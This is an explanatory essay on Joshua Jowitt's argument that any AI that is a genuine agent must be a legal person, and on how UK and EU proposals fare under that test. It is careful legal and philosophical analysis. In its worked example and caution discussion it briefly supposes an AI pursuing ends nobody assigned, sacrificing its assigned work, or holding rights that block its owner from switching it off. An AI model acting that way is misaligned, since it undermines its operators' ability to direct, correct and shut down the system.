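# Joshua Jowitt's 2021 article on AI legal personhood and the laws proposed for it

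## The article and the legal ideas behind it

Joshua Jowitt (2020), in *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case*, argues that a legal system must recognise an artificial intelligence (AI) as a legal person if the AI is an agent. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold legal rights, duties or both. An agent is a being that chooses to act for purposes of its own. The argument does not depend on any existing AI being an agent. Jowitt asks whether the law could recognise an AI that might be an agent as a legal person.

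Jowitt is a senior lecturer at Newcastle Law School in England. According to a note in his *Digital Assets* (2025), most of his work on legal status concerns nonhuman animals and brain organoids (small structures that researchers grow from stem cells to model parts of the brain), with AI as a related interest. He also sat on the working group for *Neural organoids*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' report on the ethics and governance of organoid research.

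The journal *AI & Society* accepted the article on 9 April 2020, published it online on 24 April and printed it in June 2021. Jowitt describes the proposals he assesses as currently making their way through the legislatures of the United Kingdom and the European Union, but "currently" refers to spring 2020, not 2021.

Jowitt starts with the philosopher Alan Gewirth's moral argument that human beings base their claims to rights on their agency, and contradict themselves if they deny the same rights to other agents. Jowitt concludes that wherever the law lets only legal persons enforce rights, it must make every agent a legal person, and that a rule excluding agents is not valid law. He then defends this conclusion against the narrower account of legal personhood that Joanna Bryson and two co-authors had proposed for AI. Finally, he assesses the UK and EU proposals.

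In the second step, Jowitt treats agency as a sufficient but not a necessary condition of legal personhood. Every agent must therefore be a legal person, but the law may also give the status to things that are not agents, and it has done so for a very long time.

### What lawyers mean by "person"

In everyday English a person is a human being, but in law the word is closer to a label. Writing for Middle Temple (2024), one of the bodies that admit barristers in England, Jowitt and the judge Sir Colin Birss explain that the label marks its bearer as able to hold legal rights, duties or both. They add that "person" shares a root with "mask", and that putting on the mask makes an entity visible to the legal system. On this orthodox view, everything else is a thing, which somebody can own.

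Companies are the familiar example of legal persons that are not human. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, writes that legal personality normally allows a company to sue and be sued, make contracts, incur debts, own property and commit crimes. Nobody who accepts this thinks a company is a human being. But companies are groups of human beings, so a sceptic might say that the law is only dealing with those people under the company's name.

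That reply is harder to make about a river. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. Section 12 describes the Whanganui, from the mountains to the sea, as an "indivisible and living whole", and section 14 gives it all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Since a river cannot instruct a lawyer, the Act sets up an office of two people to act in its name. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other.

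Many lawyers think a legislature can make anything a legal person. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, disagrees, and asks what it could mean to confer the status on one sip of coffee. For Kurki, a legal person has to be something for which things can go well or badly. A statute like New Zealand's is valid law, but scholars may conclude that the river itself being a person is not the best explanation of it. One could say, for instance, that the Act gives two office-holders a set of powers and specifies whose good they are to pursue. The same doubt could arise over a statute that declared an AI to be a person.

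In *Bebb v Law Society* (1914), by contrast, a human being fell outside the legal meaning of "person". Gwyneth Bebb had taken first-class marks in law at Oxford. In December 1912 she and three other women applied to sit the preliminary examination for solicitors, and the Law Society returned their fees. The governing statute, the Solicitors Act 1843, used the word "person" for someone becoming a solicitor. According to Kingsley Napley's *A woman is not a "person"* (2018), it also provided that masculine words covered women unless the context ruled that out. Bebb asked the courts to declare that she was a person within the meaning of the Act, but she lost in both the High Court and the Court of Appeal.

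Jowitt and Birss cite the case for one of the court's reasons, that if Bebb married, her legal personhood would merge into her husband's and she could no longer bind herself by contract. But Hale (2019), then President of the UK Supreme Court, points out in her lecture *100 Years of Women in the Law* that only one of the three appeal judges raised marriage, and only "incidentally". All three based their decision on usage, reasoning that because no woman had ever been a solicitor, the common law must disqualify women, and only Parliament could change that. The legal historian Judith Bourne traces the supposed rule back to a medieval treatise that the presiding judge admitted was not of the highest authority.

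In *Bebb*, judges read "person" in one statute as excluding women. Parliament opened the legal profession to women in 1919. Jowitt and Birss acknowledge that Bebb did not lack legal personhood altogether, because she kept other legal rights, such as the right not to be the victim of a crime. Kurki discusses two things that came closer to a general denial of personhood: slavery, and the doctrine that absorbed a wife's legal status into her husband's.

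### Rights without duties, and moral status without legal status

The definition of a legal person above requires "rights, duties or both", and the "or" is contentious. In 2014 a New York court refused to recognise rights for a chimpanzee on the ground that legal personhood requires both, and that chimpanzees cannot bear duties. Kurki objects that requiring both would exclude infants. An infant can own property, and a representative can sue in her name if somebody injures her, yet no court will hold her responsible for anything she does. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood. Active legal personhood, which most adults have as well, adds the power to manage one's own legal affairs and legal responsibility for one's conduct.

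Jowitt's *On the Legal Status of Human Cerebral Organoids* (2023) makes the same objection to a decision by New York's highest court. In June 2022 the court ruled, five to two, that an elephant named Happy could not use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, to get out of the Bronx Zoo. One of the majority's reasons was again that a being without duties cannot have rights. Jowitt answers that the law already gives children rights while exempting them from duties, for example by setting a minimum age for criminal responsibility.

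The opposite arrangement, duties without rights, is possible in theory but difficult in practice. Chesterman notes that a court that finds an AI liable will normally order it to pay damages, which it can do only if it can own property. Anyone who wants an AI to carry liabilities will therefore probably have to give it at least the right to own property.

Happy's case also shows why moral status and legal status should be distinguished. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that one can wrong it and not merely damage it. By Jowitt's account, both the majority and the dissenting judges accepted that Happy has advanced capacities for which she may deserve protection. The majority still left her as property and said that any change was for the legislature. A company, by contrast, has legal status but, on most views, no moral status. So proof that an AI matters morally would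 not by itself make it a legal person, and a statute making it a legal person would not be evidence that it matters morally.

Kurki's theory of legal personhood affects how far Jowitt's conclusion reaches. Kurki rejects the orthodox view that holding any right makes something a legal person. On Kurki's "bundle" theory, a legal person holds a large collection of rights and duties, such as protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property and standing in court. Animals that benefit from cruelty laws may have a few legal rights without being legal persons. If that is correct, a legal system could give an AI rights and still withhold personhood. Jowitt's thesis allows for this because it covers only systems in which personhood is a prerequisite for legal rights. The New York courts clearly treat it as one, but other legal systems may not. Where a system does not, the thesis implies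 that AI agents should have rights, but not necessarily personhood.

### Useful to others, or owed to the thing itself

Legislatures have created legal persons for different reasons. A reason is instrumental if making something a legal person serves some further end. The standard example is company law, where separate personality limits what investors can lose, which encourages them to invest. A reason is inherent (Kurki says "intrinsic") if the thing deserves or is entitled to the status for its own sake, as people usually think human beings are.

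Most proposals for AI legal personhood have been instrumental. Chesterman finds that they mainly aim to have someone to blame when an AI causes harm and someone to reward when it produces something valuable, such as an invention. The European Parliament had the first aim when it suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. Chesterman also notices that writers in the wider debate argue from usefulness but use examples of machines that nobody could tell apart from human beings, which suggests that they are really thinking about whether AI deserves personhood.

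An instrumental case for legal personhood fails if something else serves the same purpose better. A good compulsory insurance scheme, for example, might remove the need for electronic persons altogether. Insurance would not weaken an inherent case, because that case rests on what the being is owed. A legislature that refuses a being a status it is owed therefore wrongs that being, whereas one that rejects an instrumental proposal has at worst made poor policy.

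Jowitt's case for AI personhood is inherent, meaning that it does not depend on whether personhood would be convenient for anybody else. In *A constitutivist account of legal personality*, Jowitt (2026) allows for both kinds of reason by sorting legal persons into two tiers. "Core" legal persons have moral status on his theory, and legislators have a positive obligation to recognise them. Officials may choose whether to recognise "penumbral" legal persons, which lack that moral status. Companies would presumably fall in the second tier.

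### When is an unjust rule still law?

An inherent reason for making something a legal person is, so far, only a moral reason. As Kurki says, even if something morally ought to be a legal person, that does not yet legally oblige any judge to treat it as one. Whether morality can create such a legal obligation depends on what makes a rule valid law, and legal theorists disagree about that.

Natural law theory, in the sense relevant to Jowitt, is the view that a rule must meet certain moral requirements to be valid law. Its old slogan, that an unjust law is not law, is commonly attributed to Cicero, Augustine and Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law*. Legal positivism is the view that validity depends on social facts, such as whether the right body enacted the rule, and not on the rule's merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*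 quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Positivists can still think a law's merit is important, but they treat it as a separate question from the law's validity.

A 1941 Nazi decree that stripped Jewish emigrants of German nationality, and led to the confiscation of their property, illustrates the disagreement. A natural lawyer can say that the decree was too unjust ever to become law, so the emigrants remained legally German. A positivist will say that it was German law because the government in power enacted it as law, but that it was wicked and people had every reason to resist it. The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this argument against Gustav Radbruch, a German jurist who had held broadly positivist views before the Nazis came to power and turned against them afterwards. According to *The Grudge Informer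 Case Revisited*, Hart thought Radbruch greatly overvalued the bare fact of legal validity, as though calling a rule valid settled whether anyone should obey it.

The decree came before the House of Lords in 1975 in *Oppenheimer v Cattermole (Inspector of Taxes)*, a tax dispute that turned on whether a British subject of German origin had kept his German nationality. The law lords expressed the view that English courts should refuse to recognise a law of this sort as law at all. This appears to support natural law, but not conclusively, because a positivist can describe the refusal as a rule of English law about which foreign laws English judges will apply.

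Natural lawyers had applied their theory to legal personhood before Jowitt. Kurki quotes John Finnis, who holds that courts need a just account of who is a person, prior to any legislation or even a constitution, and should read legal texts to fit that account as far as they can. Finnis applies this to *Dred Scott*, the decision in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and to the unborn. If a constitution commits a country to equality, positivists can agree that judges there have a legal reason to extend personhood to beings who do not yet have it. But that reason comes from the constitution, so judges in a country with a different one may not have it.

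Jowitt belongs to a secular branch of the natural law tradition, and Newcastle University's page *Dr Joshua Jowitt* describes his work as a challenge to the positivism that dominates English-language legal theory. He also wrote a companion piece on "novel beings", a term that covers robots and biologically engineered creatures as well as AI. In its abstract, which the blog post *Thing Rights* (2022) reproduces, he argues that it is "at least morally desirable" for legal systems to give personhood to all such beings that are agents. A positivist could accept that argument and lobby Parliament to change the law. In the *AI & Society* article, Jowitt makes a stronger claim that no positivist can accept as it stands. He argues that in any system where rights depend on personhood, a statute denying personhood to an AI that is an agent would fail as law, even if the legislature had passed it properly.

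## Jowitt's case that every agent must be a legal person

To defeat a statute that a legislature has properly passed, Jowitt needs a moral principle that nobody can consistently reject. He takes one from *Reason and Morality* (1978), by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth began from the fact that a person acts on purpose, rather than from a moral premise, because a sceptic could refuse a moral premise. He tried to show that acting on purpose already commits the person to respecting the rights of others.

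### Gewirth's argument

The argument is in the first person, because each agent has to go through it from its own point of view:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I value that purpose, at least enough to act for it.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to act for them at all.
4. So I must claim a right to freedom and well-being, meaning that I must hold that others ought not to take them from me.
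5. My only ground for this claim is that I am an agent.
6. So I must grant the same rights to every agent.

An agent can value a purpose without morally approving of it, as a burglar picking a lock values getting it open. Gewirth defines freedom as control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice, and well-being as the conditions that action generally requires, beginning with life, health and some mental balance.

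The claim that matters most for AI is that agency is the only ground for these rights. Suppose a woman says she has them because she is human. She would then have to accept that, if she were not human, nobody would owe her freedom and well-being, even though she would still need them for everything she wanted to do. But that need was her reason for claiming the rights, and it comes from having purposes, whatever her species. Her being human is therefore irrelevant, as are her intelligence and her having been born rather than built. She claims the rights because she acts for purposes, so consistency requires her to accept the same claim from anything else that does. Gewirth called this the Principle of Generic Consistency: every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all agents, or contradict itself.

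Jowitt (2021), in *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, explains why Gewirth's followers call the argument "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because it follows a series of claims that an agent makes, as if in conversation, and necessary because anyone who accepts one claim must logically accept the next. The conclusion is about what agents must accept, so Gewirth does not need to show that rights exist independently of anybody's point of view. An AI that was an agent would also have to accept the conclusion, and would owe human beings the same respect that they owed it.

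### Needing something and having a right to it

The best-known objection is that an agent can need something without being committed to claiming a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that claims to rights make sense only where a society already has rules that establish rights. Without them, claiming a right would be like presenting a cheque for payment in a society without money. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can want others to leave it alone, and resist them when they do not, without thinking that they are breaking any rule. For example, a chess player may badly need to keep her queen without thinking that her opponent would be wrong to take it.

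The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth in a book, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He replies that the argument derives the right from the agent's valuing of its purposes, not from the bare fact of a need. Because an agent values its purposes, from its own standpoint it *must* have whatever all of them require. It would contradict itself if it held that others may take those things away, so it has to hold that they ought not to. At this point in the argument, "I have a right" means only that. The claim rests on the agent's own interests alone, and other people have no reason yet to care about it. It becomes a moral claim when the agent has to extend it to everyone else. The chess player's case is different because she can lose her queen, or the whole game, and go on to do something else, while an agent that gave up freedom and well-being altogether could not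 pursue anything.

This reply works better against MacIntyre than against Williams. An "ought" that an agent addresses to others from its own standpoint does not obviously depend on any social institution. But Williams's agent could fight others off without saying either that they may interfere or that they ought not to. Beyleveld has to show that an agent must take one of these two positions, and many philosophers doubt that he has.

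In a 2012 article in *Human Rights Review*, which Jowitt cites, Beyleveld concedes that Gewirth's argument has met widespread scepticism and offers a second way to reach Gewirth's principle. He argues that anybody who already believes that human beings are equal in rights has accepted the disputed step, and must then interpret those rights in line with the principle. That should appeal to lawyers in countries that have signed human rights treaties. It is less clear that it helps an AI, since somebody who starts from human equality may want to limit equal rights to human beings. Jowitt's case for AI therefore seems to need the original argument, including its most disputed step.

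### From a moral right to an invalid rule

Even if Gewirth is right, he has only shown that agents have moral rights. Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword argued in *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986) that Gewirth's principle is also a condition of legal validity. Jowitt defends the same view and applies it to AI in the *AI & Society* article.

Most practical advice is conditional. The advice to leave now to catch a train, for example, applies only to someone who wants to catch it. Gewirth's principle also starts from what an agent wants, but every agent wants something and needs freedom and well-being to get it, so no agent can escape the principle by not caring. In his doctoral thesis, *The Necessary Moral Foundation of Law*, Jowitt concludes that the principle binds all agents categorically, whatever else they want.

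*Agency, Morality and Law* (Jowitt, 2022) turns this into a theory of law. Jowitt argues that the purpose of law is to guide action. Legal rules must therefore belong to the same hierarchy of reasons as everything else that bears on what a person should do, with Gewirth's principle at the top. A rule that requires what the principle forbids cannot give anybody a sound reason to act, so it cannot serve law's purpose. A rule is therefore legally valid only if it is morally permissible under the principle.

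Suppose that a country's courts enforce rights only for legal persons, that a statute says no AI can be one, and that some AI is in fact an agent. By Jowitt's reasoning, any judge who hears the AI's case is also an agent and must accept that it has rights to freedom and well-being. But the statute requires her to treat it as property, which she cannot do without contradicting herself. Jowitt concludes that the rule restricting personhood is not a valid legal norm. A positivist will answer that the rule is bad but still legally valid.

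Another difficulty does not depend on positivism. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* warns that even the most extreme natural lawyers would concede that moral relevance does not by itself create law. Jowitt can agree, because he treats morality as a test that rules have to pass, and the rules can still come from legislatures and courts. But such a test can only remove rules. If the statute excluding AI fails, an AI agent returns to the legal position it had before Parliament passed it, and in a country whose courts had never treated such a thing as a person, it might still have no standing. Jowitt's article makes the stronger claim that a functioning legal system *must recognise* every agent. That recognition would require a judge to read "person" widely enough or a legislature to act.

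### Where the duty stops

Agency is sufficient for legal personhood but not necessary, so companies and rivers can remain legal persons even if they are not agents in Jowitt's sense. A newborn child also keeps her legal personhood although she cannot yet choose her purposes. A legislature could likewise make a legal person of an AI that is not an agent for a practical reason, such as simplifying compensation claims, but it would not wrong the AI by refusing. It would be a mistake to argue that an AI cannot be a legal person because it is not an agent, or that it must be an agent because a statute has made it a legal person.

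The duty also lapses where a legal system protects an agent's rights without making it a person. How often this happens is disputed. Kurki's chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* adds the example of a foetus to that of animals. If a right is a legally protected interest, a foetus has rights against certain forms of abortion, yet most lawyers would say it is not a legal person. Jowitt accepts that recent scholarship has questioned the orthodox view, but says that most jurisdictions still make personhood a condition of having rights.

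His paper on brain organoids also suggests that some kinds of protection would not be enough. British law requires ethical review and a weighing of the harm before scientists experiment on certain animals. Jowitt endorses similar rules for organoids as a minimum, but considers them weak because they leave the protected being as somebody's property. By the same reasoning, a statute that required companies to treat their AI agents decently but gave the agents no claims of their own would presumably not fulfil a legislature's duty.

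### Bare agency, and how anyone could detect it

Jowitt's threshold for legal personhood is noumenal agency, which he also calls bare agency. The term "noumenal" comes from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished phenomena, or things as they appear to us, from noumena, or things as they are in themselves. Jowitt sets aside all of an agent's particular characteristics, which leaves only the ability to choose to act because one desires some end, rather than from reflex or natural impulse.

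An agent in this sense must have desires and make choices, so a thermostat does not qualify, however reliably it keeps a room warm. An agent does not need language, high intelligence or any sense of right and wrong, and many animals may qualify. Jowitt adopts what he calls the standard view of agency and does not try to defend it. On that view, roughly, an agent acts intentionally, and its desires and beliefs explain what it does. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a paper from January 2026, similarly defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally and to produce actions that are one's own.

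Nobody can observe another being's desires and choices directly. Jowitt cites Thomas Nagel, who argued in "What is it like to be a bat?" (1974) that someone could know every physical fact about a bat and still not know what its experience is like for the bat. People infer one another's desires and choices by analogy, since they have similar bodies and behave in similar ways. An AI does not have a similar body, and its similar behaviour may have another explanation.

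In *La L3-37 Continue*, a 2023 chapter on the droids of *Star Wars*, Jowitt lists traits that seem to call for moral concern. The droids express emotion and disagreement, adjust their behaviour to their surroundings and appear to feel pain. A chatbot can produce text that expresses emotion and disagreement. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said in June 2022 that the company's LaMDA system had become sentient, Juan Lavista Ferres of Microsoft replied that it looked human because Google had trained it on human data. Jowitt recounts this exchange but does not take a side. He thinks regulators will learn more from animals, whose moral status is comparatively settled, than from speculative technology like LaMDA.

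Jowitt takes a precautionary approach to organoids, which may or may not be sentient. People can either respect such a being's possible moral status or ignore it. Of the four resulting combinations, the only wrong one is ignoring the status of a being that has it. He therefore argues that people should treat a being as sentient when there is enough evidence that it might be. Jowitt endorses a low threshold from the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, who would regulate research on an organoid once any serious and credible theory implied that it was conscious. This reasoning concerns sentience rather than agency, but Jowitt takes part of it from Beyleveld's 2012 article on Gewirth's principle, and one could easily restate it for agents.

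The argument for caution would be harder to apply to AI. With organoids, excessive caution means stricter rules for laboratories. Giving legal rights to an AI that was not an agent could prevent its owner from switching it off, or let a company blame the AI for the company's own negligence. Jowitt's four combinations do not include harm to other people, which could be large with AI.

In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) considers whether artificial agents should have rights like those society gives to group agents such as companies, provided they meet the conditions for being that kind of agent. This avoids most of the detection problem, because treating a company as an agent doesn't require working out what it is like to be one. But such a test would not be enough for Jowitt. A system that passed it but wanted nothing would have no purposes to value, so Gewirth's argument would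 not apply to it.

### A worked example: one day of programming

Applying Jowitt's definition to a present-day system makes the difficulty more concrete. The application and its result are not Jowitt's own verdict.

Suppose that in late 2026 an engineer asks an AI agent to translate a company's billing program from an old programming language into a newer one, which would take a skilled programmer about a day. The system reads the code, writes a plan and begins. When its tests show that the two languages round fractions of a penny differently, it tries one fix, abandons it for another, and reports back once every test passes. Developers call software like this an "agent" because it works without step-by-step instructions, but that does not show that it is an agent in Gewirth's sense.

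The difficulty of the job is irrelevant to whether the system is an agent. A toddler who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits is probably an agent, even though she cannot program. Running on computer chips doesn't count against the system, and neither does being built and owned by a company. If ownership were a reason to deny agency, no AI that somebody owned could qualify, whatever it was like. A closing message that the system "really wanted to get the rounding right" is weak evidence of agency at best, because the system learned to write from people who did want things.

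Switching from one repair to another is more relevant, because the system was selecting means to an end, which looks like more than a reflex. But Gewirth's argument starts from a purpose that the agent has chosen, and this one came from the engineer. That doesn't settle the question either, since employees also work on other people's projects, though an employee has her own purposes in taking the job and could resign if it stopped serving them.

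Evidence of agency would have to show that the system has purposes of its own. The system might pursue an end that nobody had assigned it, and do so across unrelated tasks, or it might sacrifice success at its assigned work for that end. It would also help if researchers found states inside it that worked as preferences and did not merely generate talk about preferences. A sceptic could object that training had put those preferences there, but upbringing also gives people many of their purposes. One difficulty is that the engineer would probably report much of this behaviour as a fault.

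The billing job on its own shows none of these things. The system's behaviour was directed at a goal, but that doesn't establish whether anything in the system chose the goal or cared about it. On that evidence, Jowitt's argument does not require anybody to recognise the system as a legal person, although the system could still be an agent. It is also unclear what the person would be. It might be the single run that ended when the tests passed, or the underlying model, which may be doing thousands of other jobs at the same moment. Until somebody settles that, it is hard to say what the system's well-being would consist of.

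### How Jowitt's position has developed

Jowitt first applied Gewirth's argument to animals. In 2016 he published "Monkey see, monkey sue", an article on rights for nonhuman agents. In *Legal rights for animals* (2020), he examined whether reserving enforceable rights for human beings is compatible with the concept of law. The *AI & Society* article extended the argument to machines.

Jowitt's claims have varied in strength over time. The 2021 paper on novel beings concludes only that recognising agents is morally desirable. *Agency, Morality and Law*, published after it, defends the strong version and won the European Award for Legal Theory in 2023. In a note to the later organoids paper, Jowitt summarises the 2021 paper as showing that the law's failure to protect beings it accepts as morally important is at best undesirable and at worst puts the validity of the rules in doubt.

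Jowitt has come closest to judging an actual machine with DABUS, an AI system that its creator, Stephen Thaler, named as the inventor in two British patent applications. In *Thaler v Comptroller*, the Court of Appeal noted that Thaler had built DABUS, owned it and set it running to produce the inventions. The court held in 2021 that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. One of the appeal judges, Sir Colin Birss, would have let the applications proceed, but he agreed that DABUS was not an inventor in law.

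In a 2024 piece for Middle Temple, Jowitt and Birss were open to the idea that a future machine might properly count as an inventor, but said that "neither DABUS or the current law is there yet". Such a machine might hold one specific right, which it could transfer to somebody else, and have no other rights or duties. This is a much more modest form of personhood than the one Jowitt argues for in *AI & Society*, and it does not depend on the machine being an agent with moral rights. They also called legal personhood "no more than a legal artefact", which is hard to reconcile with the view that some beings must have it whatever officials decide.

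Jowitt's April 2026 article, *A constitutivist account of legal personality*, can accommodate both. The Bonavero Institute of Human Rights' *A constitutivist account of legal personhood and nonhuman rights* describes constitutivism as the idea that moral requirements are located within the concept of agency itself. A machine given a patent right because it was convenient would be a penumbral legal person, whose status officials could grant or refuse as they liked, but an AI that was an agent would be a core legal person, and legislators would have to recognise it.

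The article concentrates on legislators, which partly answers the question of who has to act when an exclusionary rule fails. But it also commits Jowitt to what he calls a "mind-independent" aspect of legal personality, meaning that whether something is a core legal person does not depend on what anybody thinks. On this view, if an AI ever became an agent, it would have a claim to legal personhood before any court or parliament recognised it.

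## How the UK and EU proposals fare under Jowitt's test

In the last part of the *AI & Society* article, Jowitt assesses the proposals then before the UK and EU legislatures. He asks whether they fit with the claim that a functioning legal system must recognise every noumenal agent as a legal person, whatever its origins, and whether they are "future-proofed" in case an AI later becomes such an agent.

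The point about origins rules out refusing an agent legal personhood because somebody manufactured it or because it runs on computer chips. Future-proofing matters because a law can become unjust without anybody amending it. A statute that treats all software as property may wrong nobody in 2020 but be unjust by 2040 because software has changed.

The test can be read leniently or strictly, depending on what counts as fitting with Jowitt's claim. A proposal passes the lenient version if it does not exclude agents from legal personhood, and the strict version only if it would get them recognised as legal persons. Hardly any law would pass the strict version, since most laws about AI do not mention its legal status. The lenient version is better at distinguishing between proposals, but a law can pass it without giving agents any legal recognition.

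Jowitt's abstract does not name the proposals or assess them. The verdicts below come from applying the test to public documents, and Jowitt might not agree with them.

UK discussion in the years before the article was mostly about liability. According to New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018), a House of Lords committee concluded in April 2018 that liability law might need reform to take account of AI. The peers worried about who would be accountable when an algorithm decides on a mortgage, makes a diagnosis or drives a car. They added that getting answers from designers in another country could make a lawsuit slow and expensive. These questions are about which person or company should pay. A reform that addressed them would leave the status of AI unchanged, so it would pass the lenient version of the test and fail the strict one.

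### Electronic persons

The best-known EU proposal of the period appears in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to prepare a law on robots and to consider several ways of dealing with the damage they cause. Most of these were forms of insurance or compensation fund. The last, in paragraph 59(f), was to give robots a legal status of their own eventually. Under this option the law would treat the most advanced autonomous machines, if not all robots, as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that the status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

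The European Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, but this did not create any law. EUbusiness explained before the vote that the Commission did not have to propose legislation, but had to give reasons if it refused. According to *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*, 156 AI experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood, and the Commission never proposed it.

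The European Parliament feared that when a robot caused harm through behaviour it had learned, nobody could identify who should pay. Under the product liability rules of the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. If a robot leaves the factory without a defect and then learns from experience to take corners too fast, there may be no manufacturing defect to prove, and the owner may have done nothing wrong. Parliament still thought that responsibility "at least at the present stage" had to lie with a human being.

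Whether an AI agent could qualify depends partly on what counts as a robot. Parliament asked the Commission to define "smart robot" using five characteristics. The robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least a minor physical support, and is not biologically alive. The fifth characteristic, learning from experience, was optional. A machine built partly from living nerve cells would not meet this definition, and a language model might not either, unless a server in a data centre counts as a physical support. Both exclusions depend on what the agent is made of, so they would fail the first part of Jowitt's test. But the list was only a starting point, and the Commission could have dropped either requirement.

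Sophistication is also the wrong measure for Jowitt's purposes. Parliament defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control. It called this autonomy purely technological and said that its degree depended on how sophisticated the designers had made the robot's interaction with its environment. Bare agency requires no particular level of sophistication, so Parliament's measure could exclude a simple robot that wanted things and admit an elaborate one that wanted nothing. Only the exclusion would trouble Jowitt, since he allows legislatures to give personhood to things that are not agents.

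The more serious difficulty is that an electronic person would be treated as a person only for compensation claims and would otherwise remain property. A warehouse robot that is an agent and has the new status might drop a crate on a visitor's foot. Under another of Parliament's options, a public register would link each robot to a compensation fund, so the visitor could look up the robot's number, find out who contributed to its fund and make a claim. But if the owner then decided to wipe the robot's memory and sell it for parts, nothing in paragraph 59(f) would give the robot any right to object.

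The duty to pay might not give the robot even the right to own property. A debtor normally has to own something, but Parliament suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners or users might pay into the fund in return for limited liability, so the money need not belong to the robot.

*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) helps to explain how a status could be so lopsided. Passive legal personhood, the kind an infant has, works through claim-rights, which correspond to duties that others owe the holder. Whether an AI can have claim-rights is closely connected to whether it is of "ultimate value", or matters for its own sake. Parliament could design an electronic person without considering that question, because victims need compensation whether or not the robot matters for its own sake.

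Paragraph 59(f) therefore does badly on recognition but quite well on future-proofing. Parliament wanted legislation to cover developments foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, and it left open whether robots would eventually need their own legal category. A later legislature could have added rights to the status, which might have been easier than creating a new one. It could also have refused to add them because it thought robots already had enough legal personhood.

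### The European Parliament's reversal

On 20 October 2020, six months after Jowitt's article appeared online, the European Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI. Two of them expressly rejected legal personality for AI.

The first was the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which members passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. They accepted that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision might be very difficult. But they thought the law could avoid this problem by holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, much as it does with car owners. An operator of a high-risk system would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance. For other systems, the law would presume the operator was at fault unless the operator showed otherwise. Since somebody would always be answerable, Parliament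 said it was "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality.

That is a good answer to the argument for electronic persons, which was instrumental. It would not address an AI's claim to personhood based on agency, but it would not rule out such a claim either. If Parliament had stopped there, its proposal would have passed the lenient version of Jowitt's test.

Parliament went further in the text it wanted the Commission to propose. A recital, one of the introductory statements that explain an EU law, said that any legal change should start by clarifying that AI systems are not legal persons and lack a human conscience. It added that "their sole task is to serve humanity". An agent by definition has purposes of its own, so this could not be true of an AI agent. The description was probably accurate for the AI of 2020, but the recital would have remained in the regulation after the technology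 changed. Members asked for "future-proof" legislation in the same resolution, but they wanted it to exploit AI's benefits and prevent its misuse, not to prepare for AI that might have claims against its users.

The European Parliament had a different reason for opposing AI legal personality in *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), which passed by 612 votes to 66. Members thought it could reduce the motivation of human creators. On Jowitt's theory, that is no reason to deny an agent freedom and well-being, but neither of those obviously includes copyright. A legislature could recognise an AI agent as a legal person and still reserve copyright for human authors. This much narrower rule would meet Parliament's concern.

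Some lawyers thought Parliament was wrong for reasons unrelated to agency. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) proposed a "digital person" modelled on the company. They argued that a victim would be better off facing one identifiable entity nearby than a chain of developers and deployers in several countries. They also noted that companies are legal persons although they lack a human conscience.

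Papakonstantinou and de Hert's proposal would not satisfy Jowitt either. They expected human beings to run the AI, as with companies, and suggested abolishing its legal personhood where it helped somebody escape liability, perhaps in the case of self-driving cars. Under Jowitt's test, an AI agent would need claims that it could bring against the people running it. A legislature also could not take away its personhood because other people were abusing it, just as it could not take away a child's because her parents had put their debts in her name.

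Later EU legislation still makes people and companies responsible. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who provide or use AI systems and gives the systems no status of their own. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Neither law rules out rights for AI, so both pass the lenient version of the test, but neither would help an AI agent obtain them.

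### The Law Commission's discussion paper

In the UK, the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*, on 31 July 2025. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, one of its concerns was that an autonomous system might cause harm for which no person was legally responsible. Legal personality for AI was one possible solution, though according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the paper made no proposals for law reform.

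The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change. But in a passage quoted by Legal Cheek (2025), it said AI was developing so quickly that the option might need further discussion now, in case much more advanced systems arrived soon. This is close to what Jowitt means by future-proofing, although the Commission focused on how advanced a system is rather than whether it is an agent.

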